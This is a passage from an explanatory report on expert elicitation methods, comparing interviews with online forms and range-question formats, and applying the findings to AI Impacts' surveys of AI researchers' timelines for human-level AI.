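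| Attendance at a hip-hop class | 44% | 60% |
| Basketball attendance | 44% | 40% |
| *Game of Thrones* viewers | 89% | 63% |
| YouTube views | 67% | 77% |
| Film's opening weekend | 56% | 77% |
| High temperature | 86% | 70% |
| All seven | 56% | 61% |

Interviews did better in the thesis's totals, but the online version did better in the preprint's. Cruickshank apparently left out students with any incomplete answers, but this cannot explain the reversal. She counted 128 surprises among 210 online forecasts, whereas 51% of the preprint's 233 forecasts is only about 119. Adding forecasts cannot reduce the number of surprises, so either one count is wrong or the team changed its method. It seems safest to conclude that more than half the outcomes surprised the students in both modes, and to draw no conclusion from the slight difference between them.

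The preprint gives a p-value of 0.031 for the difference in surprise rates, which would make it significant, but the t-statistic beside it is −1.02. That corresponds to a p-value of about 0.31, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. Baker and colleagues describe the students as randomly placed, while Cruickshank wrote that the team alternated them between the groups. Alternation should usually produce similar groups, but it is weaker than randomisation because anyone who knows the order can predict the next person's group. The preprint is marked as under submission, and it is unclear whether a journal ever published it.

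Accuracy, measured with the multiple-quantile score, again did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.61). Baker and colleagues reported significant differences on three questions, with interviews better on basketball and YouTube and the online version better on *Game of Thrones*. However, the basketball result (p = 0.0081) was slightly above the threshold of 0.0071 that they had set to allow for testing seven questions. They suggested that interviewers could help with the calculations the YouTube question required, and that the online students benefited from an interactive chart of past *Game of Thrones* audiences.

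The difference in how much the students disagreed with each other was more consistent. On all seven questions, their medians varied more online than in interviews, with a standard deviation between 1.3 and 5.3 times as large. An interviewer can catch misunderstandings that would otherwise produce strange answers, but can also nudge everyone toward the same view. On *Game of Thrones*, the interviewed students' medians were closer together but further from the truth. If AI experts' answers also vary more online, some of the disagreement in online surveys could come from the survey mode.

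The online students showed no sign of satisficing towards the end of the questionnaire. Their forecasts on the elevator question were slightly more accurate when it came late than when it came early, possibly because they had got better at using the tool. The difference was not significant, and the two groups had only 19 and 14 students.

### The thirteen questions left out

The team could not compare the modes directly on 13 of the 20 questions. The software failed on two, the wording differed on one, and two had no observed outcome. On the other eight, the true value lay outside the scale that the online students first saw. Cruickshank scored these eight anyway:

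| Question | Initial online scale | True value | Average penalty score, online relative to interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the jogging track | 20–280 | 10 | 20 times as high |
| People using the recreation center | 1,000–9,000 | 218 | 22 times |
| Time for a basketball crowd to leave | 20–220 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 6.5 times |
| Tweets per second | 10,000–130,000 | 7,570 | 16 times |
| Wait at the library desk | 10–80 minutes | 3 seconds | 15 times |
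| Wait for a library computer | 10–80 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 5.8 times |
| Wait for stir fry | 10–80 minutes | 3.7 minutes | 4.9 times |
| Wait for ice cream on a warm day | 10–80 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 2.6 times |

A higher score is worse, so the interviewed students were more accurate on every question in the table. The difference was statistically significant for every question except the one about the jogging track, where the p-value was 0.058.

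Baker and colleagues blamed anchoring. In the question about the library computer, for example, the designers had preset the answer line to run from 10 to 80 minutes. The form first asked for a low value. Without the line, a student might have thought of a minute or two, but with it she would tend to start at 10 and move down a little, if at all. She then chose a high value, and finally a median between the two. A median of two or three minutes, though correct, would have looked strange to her by then. Asking for the extremes first gives little protection against anchoring when the screen already shows a range.

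Although the students could extend the line, they may have assumed the designers had a good reason for starting at 10 minutes. The interviewed students saw no line and could answer in any units. Because no group saw the same online question with a different scale, the experiment cannot separate anchoring from the effect of awkward units. The two problems are closely related, since someone who expects a three-second wait has to enter 0.05 minutes.

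An expert who thinks human-level AI is 18 months away would have the same difficulty with a line marked in decades, because she would have to fit her whole early range into a tiny part of it.

Leaving out these eight questions is reasonable when testing whether a well-built form can match an interview, but it overstates how well forms will perform in practice. The designers had tried to choose sensible scales, and they discovered that eight had failed only after seeing the true values. With AI timelines, they would have had no true values to check against, and the answers could have passed for genuine expert opinion. Baker and colleagues called this their greatest concern.

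Anchoring may also have affected the seven questions they kept. The *Game of Thrones* scale ended at 10 million viewers and the true figure was 10.11 million, so under a strict rule they would have dropped that question too. Cruickshank explained that they kept it because HBO had let people watch the episode for free, and the interviewed students had mentioned a lower subscription fee as a possible reason for a large audience. Without this question, the counts in her thesis give surprise rates of 51% in interviews and 61% online, so the finding that the two modes performed equally depends partly on a debatable decision to keep it. For YouTube views, the scale ran from 10 to 140 million and the true figure was 20.6 million. The average median was 24 million in interviews and 43 million online, as one would expect if the long upper end of the scale had pulled the online students' answers up.

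Baker and colleagues recommended building the number line from each person's own low and high values, letting people choose their units, testing online forms more thoroughly than interview protocols, and analysing the answers as they arrive. If people seem to have misunderstood a question, the analyst can then go back to them and correct the question for everyone else. This would probably have caught some of the problems in the experiment, such as the software failures. It is less likely to catch anchoring, because anchored answers can look sensible. An AI survey could test for anchoring by showing different scales to random halves of the sample.

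### Time per expert

The online students' median time of 36 minutes includes any breaks they took with the page open. The fastest finished in 11 minutes and the slowest took more than 20 hours, presumably because of such a break. The interviews ranged from 64 to 123 minutes and took about 59 hours in total. At the same pace, interviewing 1,000 AI researchers would take about 1,500 hours, and at the pace of the carbon-capture interviews it would take 2,000 to 8,000 hours. Online forms also take more total time as the number of experts grows, but the experts spend that time instead of the analysts. Baker and colleagues nevertheless warned that the savings may be smaller than analysts hope, because a good online form needs so much preparation and testing.

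Remote elicitation doesn't always save experts time. Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *EXPLICIT*, compared face-to-face sessions with an emailed spreadsheet among 15 family doctors. The email sessions took 13.5 minutes on average and the face-to-face sessions about 10.5, although the difference could easily be due to chance in such a small group (p = 0.1).

The doctors who answered by email expressed less uncertainty, as the remote experts did in the pooled energy studies. When Grigore and colleagues combined the individual answers, however, the two modes produced similar distributions. This is possible because a combined forecast includes both the uncertainty of each expert and the disagreement between them. If every expert has equal weight, then:

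variance of the combined forecast = average variance of the individual forecasts + variance of their means

Experts who are each very confident can produce a wide combined forecast if they disagree enough. A combined curve from an online survey of AI researchers could look suitably uncertain even if every researcher was overconfident, so comparing interviews and online surveys by their combined curves could miss the effect interviews are supposed to have on each expert's overconfidence.

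### Online workshops and video interviews

More recent work in health economics has also examined the choice between remote and facilitated elicitation. Forsyth, Ren and Jen, in *Facilitator-Led vs. Remote Components Within Structured Expert Elicitation of Survival Outcomes*, reviewed the use of elicitation to forecast how long patients will survive. *Enhancing Expert Elicitation in Health Technology Assessment* describes two workshops on the same subject, one online with six experts and one face to face with five others. Because the groups were small and made up of different people, any difference in their forecasts could easily come from who attended.

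No controlled study seems to have compared one-to-one video interviews with the other two modes. Video would remove the travel but keep the follow-up questions, and an expert could still say that the units are awkward or that the event may never happen. These were the main advantages of interviews in the two Baker studies, and none requires the interviewer to be in the room. The carbon-capture team counted its two phone interviews as interviews, which seems sensible, but two are far too few to test whether remote interviews keep these advantages.

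### What students can show about AI experts

The outcomes were known within months, so the researchers could find out how narrow the students' ranges were and how many of the online scales were wrong. There is no obvious reason AI researchers would be immune to a misleading scale. They may even be more susceptible than the students, because they have no past arrivals of human-level AI to compare with the numbers on the screen.

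It is much less clear whether the similar performance on the seven remaining questions carries over. Baker and colleagues expected their findings to be indicative for professionals, but called for field tests with real experts. The students answered precise questions about familiar things, often with past figures in front of them. Before forecasting the elevator ride, for instance, the interviewed students heard that it had taken 27 seconds on one day and 66 seconds on another. An interviewer had little to structure and few hidden assumptions to bring out. An AI expert has to decide what counts as human-level AI, what might speed it up or stop it, and whether to include the chance that it never arrives. Interviews could help more with questions like these, but the experiment didn't test that.

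Interviews about AI timelines could also do more harm than the Amherst experiment suggests. A student's reputation doesn't depend on an answer about an elevator, and the interviewer probably has no strong views about it either. Because the experiment used a single interviewer and such neutral topics, it offers little evidence about how much an AI expert's public commitments, or the interviewer's own timelines, would affect the answers.

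## Experiments on asking experts about extreme outcomes

The SRI interviewers believed that asking about extremes widened people's ranges, but an interview can't show whether the question or the person asking it makes the difference. Psychologists can test the question alone by putting it in writing, giving it to one group and not another, and checking the answers. Ranges tend to contain the truth more often when people are asked for them in several pieces, but telling people to imagine that their range is wrong, which is closer to what the SRI interviewers did, has had little effect on ranges. Most of the participants were students or members of online panels, although two of the research teams tested professionals.

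### Asking for the range in pieces

The simplest change is to ask for each end of the range separately. The analyst asks for a value that the truth has a 90% chance of exceeding, then for one that it has a 90% chance of falling below. Together the two answers make an 80% range, which the analyst would otherwise request directly. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, tested such formats on questions like the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author give hit rates (the share of ranges that contain the truth) of 39% for the single range and 57% for the separate ends. The extra question raised the hit rate considerably, but left it well below 80%.

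Soll and Klayman think people search their memory again when estimating the second end of a range and find different evidence. An experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) fits this explanation. They asked some people only for a low value and others only for a high one, and the resulting ranges were wider than those of people who gave both.

Many protocols also ask for both ends of the range before the best guess, so that the expert doesn't anchor on the guess. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) tested this order in three online experiments with 550 Canadian and American adults. The participants answered 18 questions whose answers were percentages, such as the share of a person's bones that are in the head. Some questions were about the other participants' habits, so nobody could look up the answers. One group gave its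 best guess first and the other gave it last.

| Experiment | People | Width, best guess first | Width, best guess last | Hit rate, first | Hit rate, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 179 | 42.0 points | 42.7 points | 62.4% | 67.6% |
| 1b | 217 | 43.6 | 41.4 | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| 2 | 154 | 38.6 | 41.9 | 60.5% | 64.3% |

The hit rates are for ranges that the team had adjusted to 80% confidence. Order had no significant effect on the widths or the hit rates. The best guesses were slightly more accurate when they came last, but Mandel and colleagues doubted that this justified the extra questions. Earlier, Block and Harper (1991) had found in *Overconfidence in Estimation* that people's ranges were better calibrated when they gave their best guess first, while Soll and Klayman had found no difference.

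These participants were not experts, and in the last experiment 286 of the original 545 failed an attention check. Percentages are also limited to between 0 and 100, whereas an arrival date has no upper limit. Still, there is little reason to expect the order of the questions to matter more for AI timelines, since a researcher who has publicly predicted 2035 already has that date in mind before the first question.

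### Letting experts set their own confidence

The four-step question asks for a realistic low value, a realistic high value and a best guess, then asks how confident the expert is that the truth lies between the low and high values. This way, the expert doesn't have to find a range that matches a preset probability. *Reducing overconfidence in the interval judgments of experts* (Speirs-Bridge et al., 2010) tested the format in three studies, two with epidemiologists and public health experts (21 and 24 people) and one with 34 ecologists and biologists. The experts predicted disease rates or the populations of marine invertebrates. Their 80% ranges contained 68.1% of the outcomes, an overconfidence of 11.9 percentage points (uncertainty range 3.5 to 20.3).

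The team called this a substantial improvement on previous studies, but those studies had different experts and questions. The second and third studies provide more direct evidence, because they compared the four-step question with a three-step version that fixed the confidence level in advance. The four-step version did better by 0.61 standard deviations, but with so few experts, the true advantage could be anywhere from almost nothing (0.04) to very large (1.18).

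Other experiments show that the format does not reliably prevent overconfidence. Mandel and colleagues used the same four questions, and their online participants' hit rates were about as high as those of the epidemiologists and ecologists. In Welsh and Begg's *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)* (2018), 20 students and members of the public answered almanac questions in nearly the same four steps. They were 67% confident on average, but only 37% of their ranges contained the answer. That 30-point gap is far larger than the 12-point gap Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found, so the choice of questions and people probably matters at least as much as the format.

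To compare experts who chose different confidence levels, the analyst has to stretch or shrink their ranges to a common one. Mandel and colleagues used this formula for the low end, and its mirror image for the high end:

new low value = best guess − (best guess − low value) × (desired confidence / stated confidence)

Stretching a range linearly to a higher confidence level can give impossible arrival dates. Suppose an AI expert gives a low estimate of 3 years from now, a central estimate of 12 and a high estimate of 40, and is 60% confident in the range. Stretching it to 80% gives a low end of 12 − 9 × (80/60), or zero, and stretching it to 90% puts the low end a year and a half in the past. The analyst can avoid this by stretching the logarithms of the years instead, which gives an 80% range of about 2 to 60 years.

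If stretching is acceptable, the analyst could also skip the questions and widen everyone's range. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, suggests taking the midpoint of a reasonable-looking range on a logarithmic scale, raising the ratio between the midpoint and each end to the power of 1.5, and treating the result as a 50% range. In the post's example, a first range of 20,000 to 100,000 for the quarterback Tom Brady's career passing yardage becomes 13,000 to 150,000. An AI forecast of 4 to 40 years would become about 2 to 71 years, and even that would count as only a 50% range.

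The rule is free and needs no interviewer. But it adjusts every expert's forecast in the same way, so it would make a well-calibrated expert underconfident, and it can't add scenarios that an expert has overlooked. It would still be a useful baseline for interviews, because a three-hour interview should be able to produce better forecasts than a formula.

### Choosing between values

Welsh and Begg's computer program, MOLE, is meant to spare people from having to name values. It starts with a very wide range and draws two values from it at random. The user chooses the one she thinks is closer to the truth and says how sure she is, from 50% (guessing) to 100%. If she is certain that 100 is closer than 200, the program removes everything above 150, the midpoint. If she is less than certain, it removes nothing. After ten pairs, the remaining values form her range. The program calculates her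 best guess by averaging estimates based on the choices she was less sure about.

In the first experiment, 31 students estimated how many circles were on a screen. About 85% of the MOLE ranges contained the true number, compared with less than 30% when the students named the ends themselves. But someone who knew nothing about the picture could have scored 100%. The program started with a range of 0 to 400, the true number was always between 100 and 300, and the average final range was 264 wide. A range that wide, centred on 200, would contain every possible answer. The best guesses are better evidence that the program captured some knowledge. Their correlation with the true number was 0.64, compared with close to zero when the students named values themselves.

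A second experiment tested whether the benefit came just from asking repeatedly. Participants gave a range for the same picture ten times, either in a row or scattered among 30 other pictures, and the team combined each person's lowest and highest answers into a final range. These ranges contained the truth 69% of the time when the repetitions came in a row and 89% when they were scattered, compared with 91% for MOLE. The difference between 89% and 91% was not statistically significant, but MOLE took 3 minutes and the scattered questions took 17. Much of the benefit may come from collecting several fairly independent answers and keeping the extremes. An online survey of AI researchers could do something similar by repeating its questions a week later.

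The starting range is the biggest obstacle to using MOLE for AI timelines. For ten of the almanac questions, Welsh and Begg set it from zero to either two or five times the correct answer, which gave the program information that no forecaster has. The other five questions had percentages as answers, so everyone knew the limits. On those, MOLE users' ranges contained the truth more often, but the users were also more confident. As a result, they were about as overconfident (20 points) as the two comparison groups (18 and 25).

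In the most relevant test, 158 oil-industry staff in the US and UK, meeting in small groups at their offices, made real forecasts of quantities such as oil prices, share prices and temperatures 7 and 28 days ahead. Welsh and Begg had to set the starting ranges without knowing the outcomes. The MOLE ranges still contained the outcome 17 to 27 percentage points more often than ranges the staff gave directly, and overconfidence fell from about 25 points to 7. In the US, though, Welsh and Begg underestimated how much silver prices would move, so some participants could not have captured the outcome whatever they chose. The researchers dropped that question and used a wider starting range in the UK.

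The starting range for next week's oil price can be based on today's price and past volatility, but for human-level AI, somebody would have to decide whether to start with 0 to 50 years or 0 to 500. If the program drew evenly from 0 to 100 years, only about 1 in 100 of the initial pairs would have both dates in the next decade, so it would rarely ask about the early dates that matter most to planners. The program also can't record "never", so an expert who thinks human-level AI is impossible can only keep choosing the later date.

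### Dividing the whole range into bins

Haran developed another method in a dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University. It divides all possible values into bins, and the person gives each bin a probability. For an AI timeline, the bins might be 0–5 years, 5–20 years, 20–50 years, and later or never. The analyst then calculates a range from the probabilities. This method makes people consider the bins that contain extreme values without having to name such a value themselves. In 2010, Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge reported that ranges calculated this way were wider than ranges people gave directly and contained the truth more often, sometimes often enough to eliminate overconfidence.

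Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the form created some of this width. People who see eight bins may feel they should put something in most of them, including ones they consider impossible. To test whether filling in bins really made people less confident, the researchers asked participants for a best guess, had some of them fill in bins, and then measured everyone's confidence in the guess in the same way. In one study, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. They then rated how likely they were to be within five points, and chose between a guaranteed 20 cents and 40 cents if they were right.

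Hu and Simmons expected that having people assign probabilities to bins would lower their confidence. In ten preregistered studies, it usually raised confidence and sometimes made no difference. *Does Providing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, their 2021 poster, reports a total of 11,157 participants. Their explanation is that assigning probabilities reinforces what people already believe. They also tried several changes to make the bins lower confidence, but these failed or backfired.

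This is strong evidence that filling in bins doesn't make people doubt their best guess, but weaker evidence about how it affects the tails. A forecast can move probability from the values in between to both the area near the median and the extremes. After filling in the bins, an AI researcher might become surer of "about 12 years" but also raise their estimated chance of arrival next year from 1% to 5%. The second change would matter to someone planning for early arrival.

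In the football study, Hu and Simmons found almost no correlation between the width of people's 90% ranges and their willingness to bet on their guesses (r = −0.05), which complicates all research that relies on widths. People's confidence ratings correlated more strongly with betting (r = 0.28). Li, Hale and Moore, in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, also found that ranges, bets, ratings and bins agree with each other less than they should if they all measure the same thing. A technique could therefore seem to reduce overconfidence on one measure but not on another, and experts who give wider ranges in interviews may not act with more caution.

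### Imagining that the range is wrong

Welsh and Begg also tested two written prompts that resemble the SRI interviewers' challenge. In the circles experiment, the program showed people values supposedly from earlier participants, 40% below the low end of their own range and 40% above the high end. People could then revise their answers, but their ranges hardly changed and still missed the truth more than 70% of the time.

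In the almanac experiment, people first gave a range and a best guess. The program then prompted them to suppose that the truth lay outside the range, say whether it was more likely to be above or below, and revise both ends. The revised ranges contained the answer 38.7% of the time, compared with 37.3% in a separate group without the prompt. Welsh and Begg describe results from Ferretti and colleagues (2016), who tested two of the main tools of an SRI interview, values outside the range and bets. Both changed the width of the ranges only slightly, although the bets improved best guesses.

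These results are evidence against relying on a quick reminder that the truth may lie elsewhere. They don't show whether the full SRI technique works, because Welsh and Begg never asked people to explain how the extreme value could have come about. The marketing man in the SRI manual raised his upper limit only after thinking of other uses for the machine. In earlier research on questions with two possible answers, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) reduced overconfidence by asking for reasons against the chosen answer. The topic may also matter, because few people can think of a reason why a screen would contain more circles than they thought, whereas an AI researcher could describe several ways that progress might speed up or stall.

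Even with a good prompt, experts' forecasts are limited by what they know. In *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) proposed combining the judgments of technical experts with those of people who understand public policy and how technologies spread, and repeating the process. Their motivation came from a pilot study designed to help forecasters think systematically about influences beyond the technology itself. The team suggests the approach might improve forecasts, but it is too early to call it a proven remedy for overconfidence.

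The idea is still relevant to whether experts need an interviewer. A machine-learning researcher might never think of a bottleneck in electricity supply, however long she considers why AI might arrive late, while an energy analyst would raise it immediately. She could read the analyst's point without an interviewer present. An online survey could collect such points in one round and show them to all the experts in the next, though it would need a balance of points for early and late arrival.

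### Why prompts can overshoot

The main objection to all this prompting is that describing an outcome can make it seem likelier without providing any new evidence. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this with support theory, which they published in 1994. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description gets a certain amount of support from the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

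P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support. Splitting a description into specific cases usually raises its total support. People tend to give "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" a higher probability than "natural causes", even though the two cover the same deaths.

In an invented example, an expert's support for AI arriving within 5 years is 1, between 5 and 50 years is 8, and later or never is 1. If we treat each number as a share of the total, she gives early arrival a 10% chance. An interviewer then asks her to describe specific routes to early arrival, which raises her support for it to 1.7. The table also shows what happens if a matching prompt does the same for late arrival.

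| Prompt | Within 5 years | 5 to 50 years | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Early only | 16% | 75% | 9% |
| Early and late | 15% | 70% | 15% |

The early prompt alone shifts the forecast toward early dates. Adding the late prompt removes the shift, but the expert has now moved 10 percentage points from the middle to the tails without learning anything. This improves her forecast only if she was already overconfident. Tversky and Koehler also recognised that a detailed description can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, which would justify the increase, but the percentages alone don't show whether this has happened.

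Bins have a related problem. Robert Clemen and Craig Fox found that people's probabilities drift toward an equal share for each category they see, so the answer depends on how the analyst divides the range. Suppose an expert believes there is a 10% chance of arrival within 5 years, but her answers move a fifth of the way toward equal shares. If the form has the four bins described above, she gives the first one 13% (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 25). If the form splits the first five years into separate years, they make up five of the eight bins and her answers for them add up to 20.5%, so the choice of bins alone raises her early forecast by more than half.

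Interviewers can cause the same kind of shift by spending more time on one tail. Some of the energy interviews produced lower best-case costs, which could be due to this as easily as to a real reduction in overconfidence.

### A balanced script for an AI timeline

A written script can at least cover both tails equally. The question in the script below is when an AI system will be able to do everything that remote office workers do, at least as well and at lower cost. The expert is told to take account of laws, wars and shortages.

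1. What is the chance that this never happens?
2. If it does happen, by how many years from now is there a 10% chance that it has happened? A 90% chance? A 50% chance?
3. Suppose it happens in half the time you gave for the 10% chance. Describe two different ways this could come about.
4. Suppose that twice the time you gave for the 90% chance has passed, and it still hasn't happened. Describe one way it could be delayed that long and one reason it might never happen.
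5. Here are your first answers. Change any of them, or leave them as they are.

Halving the time until the early date and doubling the time until the late one makes the two prompts equally extreme on a logarithmic scale. Both prompts also ask for the same number of explanations, and a random half of the experts should see the late prompt first. The last step tells the expert that she may keep her answers, because people who have just described four extreme scenarios may feel obliged to change theirs. Experts would probably be willing to type the explanations, since the Amherst students wrote many comments online.

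The next table uses invented numbers to show how one expert might respond to different versions of the script. The percentiles are in years from now and assume that the system arrives.

| Version | Chance of never | 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | Uncertainty range | Logarithmic range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any prompt | 5% | 4, 12, 40 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Early prompt only | 4% | 2, 8, 36 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
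| Late-or-never prompt only | 12% | 5, 16, 60 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Both prompts | 10% | 2.5, 12, 55 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

With only the early prompt, all three percentiles move earlier and the gap between the outer two shrinks from 36 to 34 years. Her uncertainty range still grows by 42% because the median is lower, the same effect as in the solar interviews. With both prompts, the median stays at 12 years and the outer percentiles move apart.

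Real experts may not respond so neatly. A proper test would randomly assign AI researchers to the four versions. Those given the first version would forecast twice without a prompt in between, since a second attempt can change a forecast by itself. The test would also need to use the script on AI questions that will be answered within a year or so, to check whether the second forecasts were more accurate than the first.

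## Online surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers online in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asks when machines will outperform people at everything and randomly varies the wording, so the surveys are also an experiment on elicitation. They show that wording can shift a forecast by decades, but they don't compare online forms with interviews.

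### Three answers per person

The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Half of them, chosen at random, get the fixed-probabilities framing and estimate the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half get the fixed-years framing and estimate the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person keeps the same framing throughout the survey.

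The survey takes about 15 minutes, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Before sending it out, the team had test respondents explain how they understood the questions, which partly serves the same purpose as the SRI interview's structuring phase. The survey has no equivalent of the verifying phase. Respondents type numbers into text fields, and Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that they never see the curve the analysts later fit to those numbers.

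The next table gives the dates by which the combined forecasts reach 50% for HLMI and for a similar question about "full automation of labour". The dates from surveys up to 2023 come from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which announces the fourth survey. The dates from the 2024 survey come from a Hungarian press report on it, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

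| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, by AI Impacts, gave a forecast of 2059 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which became 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so they predate the models of 2025 and 2026.

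Forecasts can change between two surveys because researchers changed their minds or because different researchers answered. In 2023, for example, AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, although respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this problem more directly in a 2019 survey. They reworded the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but people who had also answered in 2016 got the same question as before, according to a team member's comment under *2022 ai expert survey results*. Any change in these repeat respondents' forecasts must therefore come from their views or from the ordinary inconsistency of people who answer a hard question twice. However, such a panel includes only people willing to answer twice.

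### Fixed years against fixed probabilities

In 2023, the forecast from the half of the sample given fixed probabilities reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2040, 17 years later. The forecast from the half given fixed years reached it in 2057, 34 years later. Grace and colleagues gave both halves equal weight, so the published date of 2047 combines two forecasts that were 17 years apart.

The gap does not depend on the way the analysts combined the forecasts, because it also appears in the raw answers. Adamczewski lists the medians for 2023:

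| | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed probabilities** | | |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| **Fixed years** | | |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (labour) | 50% | 10% |

The fixed-years framing doubles the wait for HLMI at both points where the two framings can be compared. The 10% date moves from 5 years away to 10, and the 50% date from 20 years away to 40. Under both framings, the 50% date is four times as far away as the 10% date, so the fixed-years framing seems to shift the early part of the forecast later without changing its relative spread.

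Forecasts for individual jobs show the same pattern. In the fixed-years half, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities half, about 85% of respondents thought the chance would reach 50% by 2043. Fixed years also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

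One possible cause is that the fixed-probabilities form has no way to answer "never", whereas the fixed-years form at least lets a sceptic enter 0%. Some respondents apparently got around this by entering enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labour was about 784,000 years, against a median of 70. However, the lack of a "never" option should barely affect the early dates, and the 10% date for HLMI doubled as well, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

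The framing also matters when comparing interviews with online surveys. If interviewers fixed the years, as the SRI group preferred, while an online form fixed the probabilities, the interviews could produce much later dates even if the interviewers themselves had no effect on the answers.

### Tasks against occupations

Full automation of labour means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition, too, concerns only feasibility. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be feasible no later than HLMI, but the forecast dates for it are 56 to 104 years later.

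AI Impacts put the questions about tasks and occupations to different random groups, so few if any respondents contradicted themselves. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations. Forecasts for occupations were later in both framings. When respondents were given fixed probabilities, the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. When they were given fixed years, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

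Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they mention several differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. That could explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years if science continues, and full automation a 10% chance within 50 years. If a typical researcher held both views and the instruction alone explained the difference, she would have to think a major disruption at least 80% likely. Any chance of undisrupted science above 20%, multiplied by 50%, would put full automation above 10%.

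The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before forecasting full automation, respondents forecast the automation of four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. This resembles the late-only prompt in the script for AI timelines above. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate has a vivid reason to choose a late date. AI Impacts could test this by asking a random half of respondents only the final question.

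*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), the preprint of the 2023 results, adds two possible misreadings. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may forecast when employers will adopt the machines, despite being told to ignore this. An interviewer could check for these misreadings by asking what the expert has in mind, but the survey team could ask only its test respondents.

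The 2023 survey also included a third way to estimate a timeline. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median answer implied that the area would reach human level after 19 years. The direct questions gave estimates of 24 years for all tasks and 93 years for all occupations.

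Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### What the gaps say about experts' beliefs

Because AI Impacts assigned the forms at random, the groups should have held nearly the same views on average before they opened the survey. The 17-year difference between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities groups must have arisen as people answered, which fits Winkler's view that questioning helps to build a forecast.

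Researchers may also have had stable forecasts that one framing distorted, but according to the preprint, nobody knows whether fixed years or fixed probabilities give more accurate answers. Using both keeps AI Impacts from relying entirely on the less accurate one, but an average of the two is still biased if either of them is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that experts have no track record on this kind of question. Scoring the two framings on nearer milestones would help, though a framing that works well for five-year forecasts might not for fifty-year ones.

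The comparison of fixed-year and fixed-probability questions is stronger evidence of unstable beliefs than the comparison of tasks and occupations. Respondents asked about fixed years and those asked about fixed probabilities are forecasting the same event, and only the form of the answer differs. The questions about tasks and occupations differ in several ways, and some respondents may have had different events in mind. That would suggest unclear definitions more than unstable beliefs, though it would still be a problem for anyone who quotes the date.

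### From three answers to a curve

To combine the two framings, the analysts need a probability for every year from every person. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each set of three answers. This is a family of skewed curves that start at zero, with one adjustable number for the shape and another for the scale. Two adjustable numbers can match two answers exactly, but usually not three, so the computer looks for the curve with the smallest total error:

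total error = sum of (stated probability − fitted probability)² over the three answers

Adamczewski found that the typical fit was acceptable but that the worst 15% or so were extremely poor. In those cases the curve tended to match two answers but not the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, or odds of 9 to 1, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, or odds of about 7,000 to 1.

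Squared error allows this because it treats a miss of 10 percentage points as equally serious everywhere. Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead, which for a stated probability p and a fitted probability q is

log loss = −[p ln(q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

The loss is smallest when q equals p. Setting q to 99.98% when p is 90% raises it by about 0.53, while setting q to 60% when p is 50% raises it by only 0.02. The first error is therefore more than 25 times as bad under log loss, although the two are practically the same under squared error.

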